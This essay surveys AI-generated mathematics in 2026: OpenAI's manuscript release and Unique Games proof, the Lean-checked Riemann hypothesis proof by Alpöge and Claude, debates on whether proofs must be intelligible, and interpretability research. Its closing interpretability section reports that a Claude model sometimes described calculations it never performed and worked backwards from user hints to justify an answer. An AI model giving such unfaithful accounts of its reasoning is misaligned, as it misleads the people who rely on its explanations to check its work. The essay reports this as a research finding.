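The other papers had no such protection. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this counts only problems found within a day, when people had read very little of the material. The case also shows how one mistake can spread when a model builds new papers on its own earlier ones.

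### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the 372 problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, is particularly awkward for anyone who thinks that AI only recombines what people already know. The conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot, concerns puzzles like this one. Ann, Bo and Cy each choose a number on a dial marked 0, 1 and 2, where 0 comes after 2. The rules are that Bo's number is one step ahead of Ann's, Cy's is one ahead of Bo's, and Ann's is one ahead of Cy's. If Ann chooses 0, Bo must choose 1 and Cy must choose 2, and all three rules hold. The puzzle is called a "unique game" because in each rule, one person's number determines the other's.

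When all the rules can hold together, finding a solution is easy even with thousands of players, because one can try each number for Ann and follow the rules from person to person. But if the last rule puts Ann *two* steps ahead of Cy, at most two of the three rules can hold. In a large game with a few bad rules, following them all leads to contradictions, and nothing indicates which rules to ignore.

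Khot conjectured that this difficulty is unavoidable. Take games in which 99% of the rules can hold at once, and others in which no more than 1% can. With enough numbers on the dial, telling the two sorts apart is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The same is true for percentages even closer to 100 and 0. (The general version allows any rule in which each number determines the other.)

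The conjecture matters because it implies that many practical problems are hard to solve even approximately. One example is Max Cut, where the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method based on a technique called semidefinite programming always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

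Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her, though many of her colleagues doubted it was true. Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, another expert, heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have a proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how he and two colleagues then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

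### A new code

Computer scientists usually prove that a puzzle is hard by translating a problem they already know to be hard into the puzzle's rules. The translation uses a *code* to replace each choice with a long string of bits, so that comparing a few bits at random reveals most cheating.

The best-known code for this purpose is the *long code*. The string for a choice contains the answer to every question of the form "is the chosen number in this set?" With three numbers there are eight sets, so the string has eight bits. A *noise test* picks a set at random, makes a few random changes to it, and compares the answers for the two sets. If the string encodes one number, the answers differ only when the changes affect that number, which seldom happens. If the answers depend on many numbers, they tend to differ more often, which reveals that the string doesn't encode a single number. Each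 comparison involves only two bits, and one determines what the other should be, so it can serve as a rule in a unique game.

The OpenAI proof also has a noise test, but it uses a different code. On the night of the release, Moshkovitz wrote to Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" by a recursive construction, one that repeatedly builds on itself. She described the code as "some alien craziness", distinct from both the long code and its more compact relative, the short code. The release also contains direct proofs of hardness for Max Cut and many similar problems, which do not use the conjecture.

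Moshkovitz is well placed to recognise a known code in an unfamiliar form, so her judgement is strong evidence that this one is new. But she made it within hours, and readers could still find a forerunner on closer reading, as happened with the unit distance proof.

Whether AI only recombines known ideas depends on what counts as recombining. In a broad sense, the Unique Games proof is a recombination, because codes, noise tests and recursion were all familiar. But Viazovska's function was also a recombination in that sense, so the broad definition doesn't distinguish machines from people. In the narrower sense of applying known constructions to new problems, the unit distance proof is a recombination, but the Unique Games proof is not if Moshkovitz is right.

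Constructing something new is different from inventing a theory. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) notes that a proof can settle a major conjecture through a new concept, a powerful extension of existing methods or a computation that was previously out of reach. He does not think AI's successes so far show that it can invent concepts and theories. He illustrates the difference with the work of Niels Henrik Abel and Évariste Galois on polynomial equations. Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five or higher. Galois explained why through the symmetries of an equation's solutions. His theory transformed algebra, while Abel's original proof is almost forgotten.

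The same may happen to the new code. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof based on another code, the half-space code, which she considers natural. If somebody finds one, it will probably become the textbook proof. That would count against the machine's proof as an explanation, but it would not make the proof less original, just as Galois's theory did not make Abel's proof less original.

### Reading the papers

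Moshkovitz had a much lower opinion of the writing. She found the Unique Games paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI. To find out exactly what the noise test guarantees, she asked Astra, which pieced the statement together from claims scattered throughout the paper. Many citations were irrelevant. The paper also didn't explain how it could rely on earlier work when theorems seem to rule that approach out. An expert would want that explanation most, and First Proof's referees had complained of the same habit of passing quickly over the hardest steps.

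A badly written proof can still contain ideas that people can explain. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and he apologised for the state of the paper they published. But he and Alpöge worked hard to understand the proof, and Gamburd (2026) recounts in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that Buckmaster then explained the main ideas of their work to Tao in half an hour by telephone.

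Gamburd contrasts that conversation with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which has 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean. When he wrote his essay, soon after the announcement, nobody had publicly said that they had read the whole proof. He accepts that people can presumably read it, but he is more worried about later proofs too intricate for anyone to follow in a lifetime. He argues that training does nothing to prevent this, because legible and illegible proofs earn the same reward from a proof checker.

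People soon began to make the Navier–Stokes proof easier to understand. Before the end of September, Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, offered a "readable and accessible version" of the half that builds the vortex. They say they contribute no original mathematics, but they introduce a simpler model that makes the construction of the inner core clearer. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) followed in November and covers the other half, on the pulses. The original manuscript made this work easier because it starts with several pages on the physics of the flow, in plain language and with diagrams. Moshkovitz seems to have had nothing comparable in the Unique Games paper.

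Other researchers are already using parts of the construction or building on similar results. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* applies the coordinates OpenAI used to follow the shrinking vortex to an older exact solution, for fluid between two porous walls that move toward each other. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) starts from any smooth flow and brings the fluid to rest in a small region shortly before a chosen time. It then inserts a small flow that blows up there, of the kind OpenAI's theorem provides. The two flows do not interfere because each is zero wherever the other is active, and the original flow's earlier history is unchanged.

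In these uses, the vortex is a tool. The unit distance proof achieved more, because its central idea settled a different conjecture within days. In August, Gowers had proposed a stricter test for machine proofs: whether their methods are new and surprising but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". Gamburd remarked that nobody had yet applied this test to the Navier–Stokes proof. Lei and Ren's clearer model of the core is a first step toward that.

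People understood far less of the October papers when the first reactions appeared. Aaronson wrote on 7 October that apparently no human had understood "just about *any*" of them, though he could already tell that some would teach experts something. One shows that a quantum computer can carry out any operation on its data efficiently if it can consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked in 2007 whether this was possible, and most experts expected that it was not. The paper proves that the table exists but gives no efficient way to construct it, which limits the result's usefulness. The faster method for multiplying matrices also interests him because its approach is completely different from those of earlier record-setting methods.

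Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI's advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion". In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future. Jordan Ellenberg, who had found the hypercubes in AlphaEvolve's output, told Quanta Magazine that there was no hurry and that mathematicians would study the results and see how they could use them. Tao was more worried. Shortly before the release, he had written that AI users were harvesting solutions "at large scale in an unsustainable fashion" and leaving whole fields less fertile. When a person solves a famous problem, talks, simplifications and follow-up questions usually follow. After October, mathematicians had to supply these for hundreds of results at once, although others had already received the credit for solving the problems.

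## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof that few can explain

On 20 November 2026, six weeks after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, without a paper. Proof checkers accepted the code within a day, but experts can so far explain only part of the argument.

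### Counting primes

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many there are up to any number x. For x = 1,000,000, the estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, an error of 130. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for large x is always less than √x × log x / (8π), which is about 550 here. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, an online fact check by plusbeauxjours, gives these figures and shows why calculation could never settle the question. The estimate is never below the true count for x up to 10¹⁹, but mathematicians have proved that it falls below the true count somewhere near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

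Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. For s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2, for example, the zeta function is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, or about 1.645. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), an illustrated guide that Claude produced at Dunn's request, explains how Leonhard Euler obtained the same number from the primes alone. He multiplied together a factor of 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ) for each prime p. At s = 2, the factors for 2, 3 and 5 are 4/3, 9/8 and 25/24, which already multiply to about 1.56. The sum and the product agree because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way.

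Mathematicians can extend ζ to the complex numbers, where it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part 1/2. Each one adds a wave to the count of primes, and the wave's height grows roughly like x raised to the zero's real part. A zero with real part 0.6 would eventually cause errors much larger than √x. These zeros lie symmetrically about the line with real part 1/2, so a proof that none lies to its right also rules out any to its left.

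Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these now hold without the condition. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are functions similar to ζ that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, where each number is 4 more than the last.

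### Two ideas from finite arithmetic

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a related result about primes. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

The successful attempt started from an easier problem. In his announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) largely reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he was leading Claude towards "combining two quite different ideas present in a toy setting". That setting is arithmetic with finitely many numbers, where André Weil proved a version of the hypothesis around 1940.

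Suppose numbers wrap around at 5, so that only 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exist. The equation y² = x³ + x + 1 should then have about 5 solutions, because each x has two, one or no matching values of y, and the average is about one. It has 8, two each for x = 0, 2, 3 and 4. By Weil's theorem, the count for an equation of this type differs from p, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around, by at most 2√p. For p = 5 that is about 4.5, and the actual difference is 3. As with the primes, the error is no larger than roughly a square root.

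Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof of many cases in 1969. He constructed a polynomial with a repeated root at every solution, just as (x − 2)³ has 2 as a root three times. The number of times a root occurs is called its *multiplicity*. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counted with multiplicity, so if every solution is a root of multiplicity 10, there can be at most 10 solutions. For a given degree, higher multiplicity gives a stronger bound.

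The other idea appears to be a new proof of Weil's theorem, and of Pierre Deligne's extension of it, that depends only on signs. The proof calculates one sum in two ways to get qN = Mᵏ + R, where M is the quantity that the theorem has to show is small and R is an error term with a known bound. If Mᵏ is positive and qN is negative, then Mᵏ cannot be larger than the size of R, because the right side would then be positive.

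Alpöge owed part of this to OpenAI. One argument in its October release looked to him like Stepanov's method without the multiplicity, and his timeline of the discovery begins that day. So at least one of the papers that hardly anyone had understood contained something that a mathematician and a different AI model could use within weeks.

### A chain of √X lifts

Stepanov's method does not carry over directly to the primes. A repeated root of a polynomial is also a root of its derivative, but whole numbers have no derivative, so multiplicity has no obvious meaning for them.

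Alpöge looked for a substitute among *automorphic forms*, highly symmetric functions that include the modular forms in Viazovska's proof. A *theta lift* turns an automorphic form with one group of symmetries into an automorphic form with a different group. Alpöge and Claude found a determinant that behaved like multiplicity two, and then saw that adding more lifts would give higher multiplicity.

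They still had to decide how many lifts to chain together. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested about √X, or about 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge says this suggestion in particular is enough to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". In hindsight it looks natural, because the multiplicity in Stepanov's method is also of the order of a square root. Alpöge says he guided the work to the right situation and Claude then "far outpaced" him.

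Alpöge played a larger role than the staff who ran OpenAI's model in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres's (2026) digest of early reactions, cites Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt. But the account of who contributed what comes from one participant. Claude compiled the timeline afterwards, and Alpöge warns that he is paraphrasing Claude on the parts of the proof he knows least. Outsiders cannot tell from the note whether Claude reasoned its way to √X or tried several other lengths first.

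### The page count

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Lean archive contains 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The archive has no comments to help a reader. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

He also wrote that a version in ordinary language had reached more than 250,000 pages, and that publishing such unreadable "slop" would be inappropriate. Newspapers and mathematicians repeated the figure, but a few days later he admitted that it was a joke. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's explanation that he finds a "big number extremely hilarious". He had expected mathematicians to see the humour, according to *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤*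 (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

Even 60,000 pages is several times the length of the longest proofs that people have written, but Alpöge said he would bet that most of the text was unnecessary. By his account, the first theorem opened with the observation that a number other than 1/2 must be either greater or less than 1/2. He had decided that he could not produce anything readable, so he let the text grow.

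### The checks

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on 21 November:

- **Is the formal statement right?** The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
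- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that.
- **Is the proof valid?** Several proof checkers accepted the export, including Breitner's.

The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run code, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker went through the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on and found no errors. Andrew Sutherland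 of MIT, whom Maier quotes, put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

Readers who suspect a mistake in Mathlib's definition of ζ for complex numbers can look instead at Robin's inequality, which the code also proves when combined with an earlier formalisation. The inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but involves only whole numbers and logarithms, so anyone who knows what a logarithm is can understand what the code has proved. It states that for every n above 5,040, the sum of the numbers that divide n is less than about 1.781 × n × log log n. The inequality just fails at 5,040 itself, where the sum is 19,344 and the limit is about 19,237.

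### What experts can explain

In the days after the announcement, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Since then, several people have produced accounts of the proof, most with a lot of help from AI.

Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into three stages. All three concern a weighted count of the primes and their powers. Each prime power n up to x contributes the logarithm of its prime multiplied by x/n − 1. The remainder is the sum of these contributions minus the expected total, x log x − (1 + γ)x, where γ is about 0.577. For x = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Their contributions sum to 9.11 and the expected total is 7.25, so the remainder is 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the remainder always stays within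 about 0.046 × √x of a fixed number, 1.84.

The hard stage shows that remainders of this kind cannot become too large. For suitable combinations of them, the ceiling is x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. This ceiling applies on long stretches of numbers, from Y to Y^(3/2), such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and these stretches occur arbitrarily far out. This stage uses the chains of theta lifts and several other large theories from modern number theory.

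The next stage shows that a zero to the right of the line would produce a wave that exceeds the ceiling. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, produces a wave that grows like x^0.6. If the ceiling is x^0.55, then at x = 10⁴⁰ the ceiling is 10²² and x^0.6 is 10²⁴, a hundred times as much. A limit on one side is enough because the wave goes both up and down. The combinations have positive weights, so the zero's effect can't cancel out. The final stage uses symmetry to rule out zeros to the left of the line.

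The last two stages use well-understood methods, and Rubinstein's guide to the proof covers them in the style of classical number theory. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and its second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages. He derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, (M), and two other estimates, which he proves from published theorems. (M) is an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, like Naskręcki's ceiling. Rubinstein reduces it to thirteen statements in classical terms but does not prove any of them outright. The guide does work through the simplest case of the construction, which comes from a figure-of-eight curve called the lemniscate.

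Later accounts are shorter but have a similar gap. McBurnett lists a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, drafted by Claude, which specifies the steps it accepts without proof. On 2 December, Olga Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that needs an estimate only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. Her sum uses inert primes, which do not split in a larger number system. For example, 3 does not split in the Gaussian integers. She too leaves the main arithmetic bound unproved.

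Experts can explain why a certain inequality about primes implies the Riemann hypothesis, but none of their accounts fully explains why the inequality is true. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. UCLA's *Has AI cracked a 167-year-old math mystery?* reports that Tao expects digesting the proof to take time and thinks a human collaborator could help. The proof has a human collaborator, Alpöge, but he has to learn much of the argument himself before he can teach it.

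### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. One edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein reports that it passed all the checks, including those by six separate proof checkers.

Sernau's shorter version follows the same method as the original, so neither the theorem nor the method seems to require the original's length. Alpöge had predicted that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". People have shortened each other's proofs in the same way, but more slowly. Paolo Ruffini's 1799 attempt to prove Abel's theorem on polynomial equations took 500 pages, and most mathematicians ignored it. Abel proved the theorem in six pages a quarter of a century later.

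The factor of 200 exaggerates the achievement, because Alpöge made little effort to keep the original short. The final length is more informative. At 76,000 lines, the compact edition is not much longer than Gauss's 60,000-line formalisation of Viazovska's proof for sphere packing in dimension 8, a proof that people understand well. It is much shorter than the 1.2-million-line formalisation of the unit distance proof. These comparisons are rough, because line counts depend on formatting and on what Mathlib already contains, but they give no reason to think the Riemann proof is beyond human readers.

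A short proof is not necessarily readable. Sernau's team also released an edition meant for readers, which is about 300,000 lines long, four times the length of the compact one.

Shortening a proof this much requires some of the abilities that Avigad associates with understanding, such as seeing which steps are necessary and which repeat others. But a proof checker can score every attempt at shortening and not an explanation of why (M) holds, and progress on explaining it has been slower.

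### Did the proof need a new kind of mathematics?

Many mathematicians expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to require ideas that nobody yet had. In May, Howlett (2026) described it in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* as a problem that hardly anyone was trying to solve. Forecasters did not expect AI to change this soon. Mowshowitz reports that in July the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a proof in the 2040s, and that just before the announcement it predicted one around 2035. When someone asked Claude to estimate the chance of success within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

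The ingredients of the proof are mostly familiar. Stepanov's method dates from 1969, and Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Nobody first had to develop a new theory like the one Galois created for equations. So the belief that only such a theory could settle the hypothesis was wrong, or at least the pieces of that theory already existed.

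The way the pieces fit together is new, and it resembles the key step in the unit distance proof. The number of theta lifts grows with the length of the sum, much as the degree of the number fields grew with the problem in that proof. In both cases, the growth makes the argument work but at first makes it look unmanageable, which fits Tsimerman's suggestion that AI systems are harder to overwhelm. If he is right, the models have an advantage in stamina, which is a difference of degree.

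A new theory could still come out of the proof. Alpöge, whom McBurnett quotes, thinks mathematicians lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". In that case the concepts would come after the theorem, as Galois's concepts came after Abel's theorem.

### Must a proof be intelligible?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede say that a proof nobody understands cannot do what mathematicians need a proof to do. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, they asked in *After Math* (2026) whether mathematics was about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. They titled their next essay, about the newer Riemann result, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

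For De Toffoli and Duede, a proof differs from other evidence because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle they can check it on their own, but to do this they have to be able to understand it, and its author has to be able to pass it on. On this view, being intelligible and shareable is part of how a proof justifies a belief. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs should lead mathematicians, many of whom regard formal proofs as the ideal, to ask what they want from proofs and to choose a different ideal.

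One reply is that mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, along with the hundreds of results that depended on it. De Toffoli and Duede could accept this and say that the knowledge is second-hand, like a belief based on a reliable witness. But nobody has to take Alpöge's word, or Anthropic's. Dozens of people have compiled the code themselves, and Rubinstein has published his scripts so that others can repeat his checks. They do have to trust a computer, as Tymoczko objected about the four-colour theorem, but people who check a long proof by hand are fallible too. The stronger part of De Toffoli and Duede's complaint is that running the checker makes a person certain that the hypothesis is true without showing them why.

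Long human proofs pose a related problem for De Toffoli and Duede. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up well over 10,000 journal pages by many authors. A mathematician who relies on it is trusting other people for most of those pages. De Toffoli and Duede allow for this, since they accept that mathematicians have to trust each other outside their own fields. But each part of the classification had an author who understood it, whereas nobody understood some parts of the Riemann proof when it appeared. This difference shrinks as people learn to explain those parts.

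This also makes it awkward to define proof by its intelligibility. Suppose that in a year number theorists can explain all thirteen of Rubinstein's statements, using the argument already in the Lean code. Under a strict reading, the Riemann hypothesis had no proof in November 2026 and acquired one later, although no step of the reasoning had changed. It seems more natural to say that the proof existed and people came to understand it. Tao's version of the demand avoids this difficulty because he calls an unexplained proof incomplete without denying that it is a proof.

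Proofs that people can understand can also be wrong. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page manuscript appeared that also claimed to prove the generalised hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo for other people to read. McBurnett describes how about ninety volunteers and their coding agents formalised it in Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument turned out to rest on one step that is equivalent to the hypothesis itself. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that human proofs often contain mistakes, and point to the ways mathematicians have learned to catch them over the centuries. In this case, formalisation was one of those ways.

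In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the packing expert Henry Cohn makes a more practical case for understanding. He argues that understanding can't be separated from usefulness, because people who lack it can't work out what they need to ask, even if a machine can answer every question they put to it.

The first follow-up to the Riemann proof is a partial test of this. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to the extended Riemann hypothesis for whole families of number fields, assuming three published theorems hold. So the method was useful before mathematicians could explain it. But Axiom did not have to come up with the question, which mathematicians had posed long before and Alpöge had named in his announcement as the next one to try.

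## How machines and people arrive at their results

Alpöge's timeline is one participant's account of one discovery, and companies have released little of what their models wrote while finding the other famous results. Researchers have looked for more systematic evidence in published papers, in finished proofs and inside the models. Comparing machines with people also requires evidence about how people make discoveries, and much of that evidence is anecdotal.

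### Ding's comparison of AI and human papers

*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compares AI and human texts about the same 11 problems, including unit distances, Navier–Stokes and the Cohn–Elkies bound on sphere packing. The AI texts are public accounts of results from OpenAI, Google's Gemini and other systems, and the human texts are 58 papers. Ding matched each AI text with up to five human papers of similar length, which gave 31 comparisons.

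A program then gave each text six scores. For most of them, it had learned to tell two kinds of research text apart by their word and phrase frequencies. The score for attention to method, for example, is high when a text's vocabulary resembles that of papers about methods more than that of papers that announce results.

Ding reports the differences in units of standard deviation, which measures how much the human papers on a problem vary. If those papers averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, an AI text scoring 0.50 would be one standard deviation above their average.

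| What the text emphasises | AI texts relative to human papers, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the stated problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Linking different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Stating assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Raising new questions | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explaining methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

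Every difference keeps the same direction when Ding leaves out any one problem. But 35 of the 58 human papers are on two problems about fluids, and five problems have only one each. A single paper cannot show how much papers vary, and Ding does not explain how the calculation handles those five problems.

The main comparison also used structured summaries of the AI research. Ding had complete AI texts for five problems and repeated the comparison on them with somewhat different scoring methods. All six differences kept their direction, but the difference for solving the stated problem shrank from 1.01 to 0.05, and the difference for raising new questions shrank from 1.09 to 0.11. Five of the six intervals now included zero, so the complete texts are compatible with no difference on those measures.

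The human authors were also writing about problems that AI systems solved later. Because they had not finished these problems themselves, they had good reason to describe methods, limits and remaining questions. Papers in which people settled famous problems, such as Viazovska's on sphere packing, would make a fairer comparison.

Ding describes the results as differences in presentation, "not direct observations of private cognition". An editor could change an AI proof's score by adding a long discussion of methods, without changing how the model found the proof. Lei and Ren came close to doing this when they wrote a readable version of half the Navier–Stokes proof.

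### Zador's map of five proofs

Ding's finding about links between fields matches what mathematicians often say about AI proofs. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador looked for the same pattern in the proofs themselves, using Claude to help him map five proofs written in Lean. Two of them, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, came from work with AI. People found the other three, which are proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's 1966 theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which Gowers, Tao and two colleagues proved in 2023.

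The map's 35 fields come from grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers by title and topic. Software assigned each Lean file to a field based on the names of the file and the results in it. Zador calculated how many fields each proof effectively covers. A proof with steps spread evenly over four fields counts as covering four, but if nearly all its steps are in one field, it counts as covering little more than one. He also calculated how often a step in one field uses a step from another.

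The Riemann proof scored highest on both measures: it covers 12 fields, and 29% of its links join different fields. Zador recalls Tao saying in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. The map fits the second possibility.

Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the map comes entirely from automatic analysis. The software sorted the steps more roughly for Navier–Stokes and Fermat's Last Theorem than for the others. Two AI proofs are too few to represent AI mathematics in general. A Lean proof also has to include any background that Mathlib lacks, so part of a proof's breadth on the map may reflect gaps in the library.

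Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more deeply than a person can. He argues that every theorem already follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means searching a vast tree of possible arguments, and that an AI system trained on every field can search more widely than any person can. However, his map shows only the path that worked, not how many others Claude tried.

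Brute force alone would be hopeless for finding long proofs. Even with only ten possible moves at each step, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ arguments of 100 steps. A person or machine that finds a long proof has to ignore almost all of these without examining them, so the search depends heavily on some sense of which directions are promising.

Zador also suggests why many mathematicians call such proofs sterile. He thinks people feel they understand something when they can compress it into a theory small enough to run in their heads. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, explains both the moon's orbit and a falling apple with a single force. A theory too big to run in their heads may work just as well without giving them that feeling. On this view, whether a proof is understandable depends partly on the reader's capacity, and shortening the Riemann proof should make it easier to understand.

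Understanding must involve more than compression, though. Both proofs about the sum of the odd numbers are short enough to keep in mind, but only the square of dots shows why the theorem is true.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Papers and proofs don't record the computation that produced them. *Interpretability* researchers study that computation by tracing how patterns of activity inside a model affect one another and the model's output. Their most detailed results so far concern very simple mathematics.

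Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing down any working. It made two calculations in parallel. One roughly estimated the sum to be near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results led to 95.

But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, as taught in schools. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own method of calculating internally. It could therefore do both well even if its explanation didn't describe its calculation.

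The method is fairly similar to how people add, since they also estimate sums and know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15. The model's pattern for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when it predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959, so it had not simply memorised the answer to 36 + 59. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

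The model's written working was only sometimes accurate. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and its internal activity included that step. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When the user hinted at an answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

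These methods capture only part of what a model computes. In 2025, analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took a researcher several hours, so the methods would have to improve a great deal before anyone could apply them to a long search for a proof.

### Steps that a model does not write down

In July 2026, Anthropic published a newer method, the *Jacobian lens*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to output that word later. Researchers can use it to identify some of the concepts a model is using but has not written down.

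*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 when it had to give only the answer. Language models process text in a series of layers. The number 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. The researchers then altered the activity in particular layers and confirmed that the calculation took place in this order, which is also the order a person would follow.

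The researchers used factual questions to test whether such hidden steps affect the answer. One question asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" before the model answered 8, and when the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Over 50 such questions, these replacements produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a separate test, replacing number words worked poorly. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may not detect how the model represents them.

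Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the patterns the lens detects make up less than a tenth of a model's activity. When the researchers removed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently and could find facts in a passage, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared.

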